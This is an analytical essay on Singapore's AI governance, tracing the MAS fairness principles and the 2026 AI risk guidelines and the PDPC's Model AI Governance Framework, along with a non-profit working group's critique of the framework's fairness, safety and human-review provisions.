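On 30 June 2022, MAS published a review of how certain financial institutions had applied the fairness principles. The review examined their policies and governance and whether these worked in actual AI systems, according to DataGuidance's *Singapore: MAS reviews implementation of fairness principles in use of AI by financial institutions*. MAS recommended that institutions consider the scope and materiality of their AI models and develop a "calibrated approach" to fairness assessments, so that more important models receive closer checks. Materiality had been part of the guidance since 2018, so the repeated recommendation suggests that some institutions had not yet worked out which models needed a full assessment.

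MAS then consulted on draft guidelines for AI risk in general from 13 November 2025 to 31 January 2026. In March 2026 it published a handbook on AI risk management, written with a consortium of 24 banks, insurers and other firms, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*.

MAS issued the final guidelines on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including generative AI and AI agents. Institutions should meet the expectations on oversight and risk management systems from 7 October 2027, and those on life cycle controls, staff and technical capabilities by 7 October 2028. Benicia Tan (2026) reported in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* that boards and senior managers should set out how much AI risk they will accept and who is accountable for it. MAS plans to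 consult again in 2027 on whether AI agents need further guidance.

The new MAS guidelines keep two ideas from 2018. Institutions remain accountable for AI that third parties develop, operate or provide, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). This is close to principle 8. Institutions can also adapt their approach to their risk profile, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026), much as firms could under materiality. The guidelines do not appear to replace FEAT, since MAS intended the draft to complement the principles, according to law firm Baker McKenzie's note on the consultation, *Singapore*.

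The main change is in legal weight. MAS offered the FEAT principles for firms to consider, while the new guidelines set out what its supervisors expect. The guidelines are still not law. Under MAS's general policy, an institution that departs from guidelines commits no offence and faces no civil penalty, but how well it follows them can affect MAS's assessment of its risk. Lee's *Evolving regulatory expectations for AI risk management for financial institutions* describes the draft as part of a shift from broad principles to "concrete supervisory expectations". *MAS Consults on New AI Risk Management Guidelines for Financial Institutions*, by the law firm Linklaters, describes the draft as less prescriptive than the European Union's AI Act but says its detailed controls would probably require major compliance work.

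The difference may be smaller in practice than in status, since MAS had already checked some institutions against the voluntary fairness principles in 2022. The key expectations MAS announced in October 2026 do not set a maximum gap between groups or require a particular measure of fairness. The bank with the 15-point gap would still have to choose its own measure, but its board would be responsible for overseeing the risk, and MAS would have firmer grounds for asking how the bank chose it.

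## What did the January 2019 Model Framework add, and what did critics say?

Iswaran released the Model AI Governance Framework on 23 January 2019 at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos. The PDPC had expanded its June 2018 discussion paper into a guide about three times as long. It kept the two principles, the three models of human involvement and the probability-severity matrix, and added advice on data, testing and dealing with customers. In June 2019 a non-profit group sent the PDPC a detailed critique. The second edition, published in January 2020, addressed some of the group's points.

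### The release in Davos

In its press release, IMDA (2019) called the framework the first in Asia to give companies "detailed and readily implementable guidance" on the ethics and governance of AI. The claim to be first depends on the words "detailed and readily implementable", because MAS had issued the FEAT principles ten weeks earlier. Those principles covered a single industry and left most of the practical detail to firms.

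IMDA and the government's digital office also signed an agreement with the World Economic Forum. IMDA and the Forum would discuss the framework with companies and collect practical examples. They also planned a "measurement matrix" that regulators and certification bodies in any country could use to assess whether companies were deploying AI responsibly. Companies could try the framework and send comments until 30 June 2019, according to the PDPC's *A Proposed Model AI Governance Framework for Public Consultation* (2019).

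### Four areas of guidance

The PDPC organised its advice into four areas:

- **Internal governance:** Decide who is responsible for AI, train them, and make sure that their knowledge stays in the company when they leave.
- **Decision-making model:** Weigh the commercial aims against the risks and choose how far to involve a person.
- **Operations management:** Check the data, select and test the model, and keep monitoring it in use.
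- **Customer relationship management:** Tell customers about the use of AI, explain decisions, and give people a way to respond.

Under the third area, which is the longest, a company should know where its data came from, train and test a model on different data, and check whether the model disadvantages any demographic group. The PDPC warned against removing attributes from the data too early, because this can make bias harder to find. For example, a bank that deletes applicants' sex from its records can no longer compare approval rates for men and women.

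The framework was for organisations that deploy AI "at scale", not for those whose off-the-shelf software gained an AI feature in an update. It did not cover legal liability, effects on employment, or the risk of catastrophic failure if a cyberattack hits an organisation that depends heavily on AI. The PDPC collected existing ethical principles in a glossary for companies to choose from, rather than writing a new set.

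### What changed after June

| Topic | June 2018 discussion paper | January 2019 Model Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Human-over-the-loop | A person makes a choice and the system suggests ways to carry it out | A person can adjust the system while it runs |
| Human-out-of-the-loop | The system follows scenarios fixed in advance | The system decides with no option of human override, and may create its own customer profiles |
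| Systems that nobody can explain | Verify that they perform as expected | Consider documenting repeatability, which is not equivalent to explainability |
| Explaining a decision | In general terms or on request | The same, with counterfactuals as one option |
| Opting out | Consider it, particularly for decisions with significant effects | Weigh six factors |
| Algorithm audits | No position on whether every company should have them | Only to answer a regulator's request |

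The new definitions made the three models easier to tell apart. The navigation system is still the example of human-over-the-loop, but now the driver can change the route during the trip, for example to avoid congestion. The PDPC also added a condition to human-in-the-loop that the system must give the person enough information for an informed decision, such as the factors it used and their weights. A system that shows a loan officer only a score would not meet this condition.

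The June paper had left open whether verifying a system could be as good as explaining it. In January the PDPC made clear that repeatability, at least, is not an equal substitute for explanation. But repeatability is a weaker fallback than verification, because a bank that tests it compares its model's results only with each other, not with a standard.

Counterfactual explanations are probably the most useful addition for customers. In the PDPC's example, a company tells a rejected applicant that "you would have been approved if your average debt was 15% lower". She learns what to change without needing to understand the model. She also learns that her debt mattered, so she can check whether the company has the right figure. But there are usually several true counterfactuals, and the company chooses which to give. For example, "You would have been approved if you were ten years older" might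 be just as accurate, but she couldn't act on it.

The six factors in deciding whether to offer an opt-out are the degree of harm, whether the harm is reversible, whether there is another way to make the decision, what that would cost, how complex it would be to run two systems, and technical feasibility. Only the first two are mainly about the customer. The PDPC did not rank them, so a company could refuse an opt-out from a serious and irreversible decision because the alternative was expensive. A company that refuses should consider offering some other recourse, such as a review.

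The PDPC moved closer to the companies' position on audits. It argued that audits take time and money and that most people would not understand the report. That is true of a technical report, but an auditor could state in one sentence whether a model rejects more qualified women than men. Under the January text, customers who suspected such bias would first have to persuade a regulator to request an audit.

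### The online shop and the sugary drinks

The PDPC illustrated the matrix with an online shop that wants to recommend food automatically, based on what customers have browsed and bought. The shop defines harm as recommending products that do not meet customers' perceived needs. The severity is low because customers decide for themselves whether to buy. The probability depends on how well the system works, but the shop chooses human-out-of-the-loop whether it is high or low.

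The PDPC added that the system might keep promoting sugary drinks to certain customers. Given the growing concern about diabetes, the shop should consider adjusting its model to promote them less.

The matrix would not have caught this problem. By the shop's definition, a customer who often buys cola and is shown more cola suffers no harm, because the recommendation suits her perceived needs well. The rating changes only if the shop counts damage to health as harm. Having an employee approve every recommendation would not help much either, since the employee would see one bottle at a time and each would look harmless. Someone has to monitor what the system recommends to the same customer over several months, whoever makes the final decision.

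In the second edition, the PDPC kept the shop example but removed the part about drinks, leaving only general advice to review the risks as norms change. It added a real case from Grab, a ride-hailing company that allocates more than 5,000 trips a minute. Grab left people out of these decisions because people could not keep up and because a poor allocation often does "little or no harm to life". But allocations also affect how much drivers earn, so the result of the risk assessment, as with the shop, depends on which harms the company counts.

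### The hospital bills

The first edition's only full case study was about UCARE.AI, a company whose software estimates patients' hospital bills before admission. Four hospitals owned by Parkway Pantai used the software. Their previous system relied on simple statistics based on quoted prices or diagnosis codes, and the case study claims a "four-fold improvement in accuracy" over that system.

The PDPC gave no error rates and did not explain how accuracy was measured. The average error might have fallen from 40% of the bill to 10%, or from 4% to 1%, and the second improvement would matter much less to a patient. The text describes the company's "scientific mission to solve healthcare problems" and ends with its contact details, so it reads like the company's own account. UCARE.AI was also one of the organisations that the PDPC thanked for feedback on the framework. The case is weak evidence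 that the system is accurate or fair, although it is reasonable to ask a company how its system works.

### The Non-Profit Working Group's response

The Non-Profit Working Group on AI's *Response to the PDPC's "A Proposed Model AI Governance Framework"* (2019) is dated 26 June, four days before the consultation closed. The nine contributors included members of DataKind SG, a group that applies data science to social causes, and Effective Altruism SG, part of a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. One contributor worked at SMU's Centre for AI and Data Governance. The group agreed that companies needed baseline guidance and commented on the framework paragraph by paragraph, often using the FEAT principles as a model.

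The working group was unconvinced by the hospital case. According to the case study, UCARE.AI's automation would reduce human bias, and discrimination by income and insurance coverage "would be effectively negated". The working group replied that the first claim could be made about almost any automated system and that nobody had explained the second. Even without income data, a model can use other data closely correlated with income. The case study also did not mention who at UCARE.AI was responsible for AI or how patients could give feedback. The PDPC removed the case study from the second edition, put shorter examples from several companies in the text and published a separate compendium of cases.

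The group also found "human-centric" too vague to be useful. A company that understood smokers' preferences very well could call its cigarette advertising human-centric. The group suggested testing the term by asking what a well-intentioned company might build that is *not* human-centric. If it is hard to think of anything, the term does not exclude much.

The PDPC left the wording of this principle unchanged, and one of its new examples supports the criticism. The drug company MSD describes "taking a human-centric approach" to a chatbot that answers employees' IT questions, meaning that it studies how employees phrase questions and which answers satisfy them. This is good design but has little to do with protecting people's interests.

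On fairness, the group wanted a clear definition in the main text and an explanation of how fairness to groups differs from fairness to individuals. The first edition defined fairness, oddly, under repeatability, where it said a decision is fair to someone if it would be the same had they belonged to a different demographic group. The group asked the PDPC to give this test its own paragraph and to warn about proxies, such as language, which can stand in for race in Singapore.

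The second edition did neither. The PDPC kept the test under repeatability and reworded it as checking that decisions stay the same when sensitive attributes "are altered". A company could take this to mean changing the race on an applicant's file and rerunning the model, and a model that ignores race but gives lower scores to Tamil speakers would pass that test.

The second edition includes a numerical standard in an example from pymetrics, a company that assesses job applicants and holds its models to the American four-fifths rule. But the PDPC presented the rule as one company's practice and did not recommend it to others.

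### Scope, safety and human review

The working group pointed out that a text about decisions does not fit AI that generates images, translates or writes. These systems can still do harm, for example if a voice assistant understands only American and British accents. The group proposed a definition of AI that included "content generation".

The PDPC did not adopt it. Its revised definition listed predictions, recommendations and classifications as examples of AI output, although Iswaran's foreword to the same edition cited GPT-2, a text generator, as a sign of how fast AI was advancing. The group had also asked for more guidance on AI that does not learn from data, but the PDPC instead stated that the framework applied mainly to machine learning.

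The critics had more success with safety. They argued that the PDPC should not leave out catastrophic failure, because companies can take precautions specific to AI. They suggested that companies keep up with the latest adversarial attacks (inputs designed to mislead a system), give staff a way to shut a system down, and be ready to return to an earlier version. The second edition added a section on robustness that recommends testing with faulty inputs and, for riskier features, adversarial testing. The PDPC kept the exclusions for cyberattacks and off-the-shelf software. The group had opposed the software exclusion because many organisations buy their AI from vendors. The PDPC did add a list of topics to raise with suppliers, such as training data and safeguards against bias.

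The second edition also dropped a passage on human review of automated decisions, a less prominent change that may matter more to customers. In the first edition, the PDPC considered it reasonable for a person to review a fully automated decision on request if the effect was material. But if an employee had already checked the decision before confirming it, the PDPC treated it as "no different than a non-AI decision". The working group objected that the software may have shaped the options the employee saw, and that it matters whether the employee understood how the software produced them. This is the same problem as with the loan officer who approves nearly everything the software suggests. The PDPC's summary of changes does not mention the deletion, so it is not clear whether the group's comment was the reason.

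### Consultation and competition

The group noticed that the PDPC had thanked only companies and trade organisations. It recommended seeking out academics and civil society, and suggested citizens' juries, in which members of the public hear evidence and give their views. The list of those thanked in the second edition has 38 names, twice as many as before, including the working group itself and A*STAR, a public research agency. Most of the others are still companies, and none is a consumer association.

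The working group's last major point was that, under voluntary guidance, a company is less likely to pay for explanations, tests and appeals if it thinks its competitors will not. The group suggested that the PDPC bring companies together to show each other that they were able and willing to follow the framework.

This is a serious problem for the government's argument that responsible AI pays off through consumer trust. Customers can rarely see how carefully a lender tests its model. If they come to trust AI in general, the careless lender benefits as much as the careful one. A large bank may still find careful testing worth the expense because it has a reputation to protect, but a small online retailer has less reason to spend the money before its competitors do. The second edition does not discuss the problem.

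The PDPC also softened its language in the second edition. In the first, organisations "should" tell customers whether they use AI, develop a policy on explanations and set up channels for feedback. In the second, they "are encouraged to" do all three. Both editions were voluntary, so this changed no obligations, but a company could now more easily say that it followed the framework without doing these things.

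### Who took it up?

In January 2020 IMDA announced that fifteen global companies had taken up the framework. The footnote to the announcement, *Singapore and World Economic Forum driving AI Adoption and Innovation* (2020), refers more vaguely to "takeup and alignment from over fifteen organisations". It names eight: DBS, HSBC, Mastercard, Visa, Suade Labs, pymetrics, UCARE.AI and Ngee Ann Polytechnic, which is a school rather than a company.

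"Alignment" could mean that an organisation changed its practices because of the framework, or that it already had similar practices and said so. Five of the eight were also among those the PDPC thanked for feedback on the second edition, so they were hardly typical. The figure shows that some well-known organisations were willing to be associated with the framework, but not how many others ignored it, how much of it the fifteen followed, or whether any customer got a better explanation as a result.

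The compendium of cases is similarly limited because it presents success stories, which give readers little evidence of how often companies fail. IMDA says it shows how organisations "implemented or aligned" their practices with the framework, and such examples can be useful to a company that wants to copy them.

The third publication that month was the *Companion to the Model AI Governance Framework* (2020), a self-assessment guide that the World Economic Forum wrote with IMDA and the PDPC. More than 60 organisations contributed. The guide consists of questions with suggested practices. The questions include whether the company tested its model on different demographic groups and whether staff can take control of a safety-critical system. Some of its advice is more specific than the framework's, such as keeping back-up procedures for when a model fails and saving older versions of the model.

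A year earlier, IMDA had promised a tool for regulators and certification bodies to assess companies. The guide is mainly for companies to assess themselves, though the foreword suggests that AI governance professionals could also use it to assess an organisation. A careful company can use the questions to find gaps, but customers would not know if a company had carelessly answered "yes" to them.

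IMDA has continued to extend the framework to new kinds of AI. In January 2026 it published a version for AI agents, which can plan and carry out multi-step tasks on a user's behalf.
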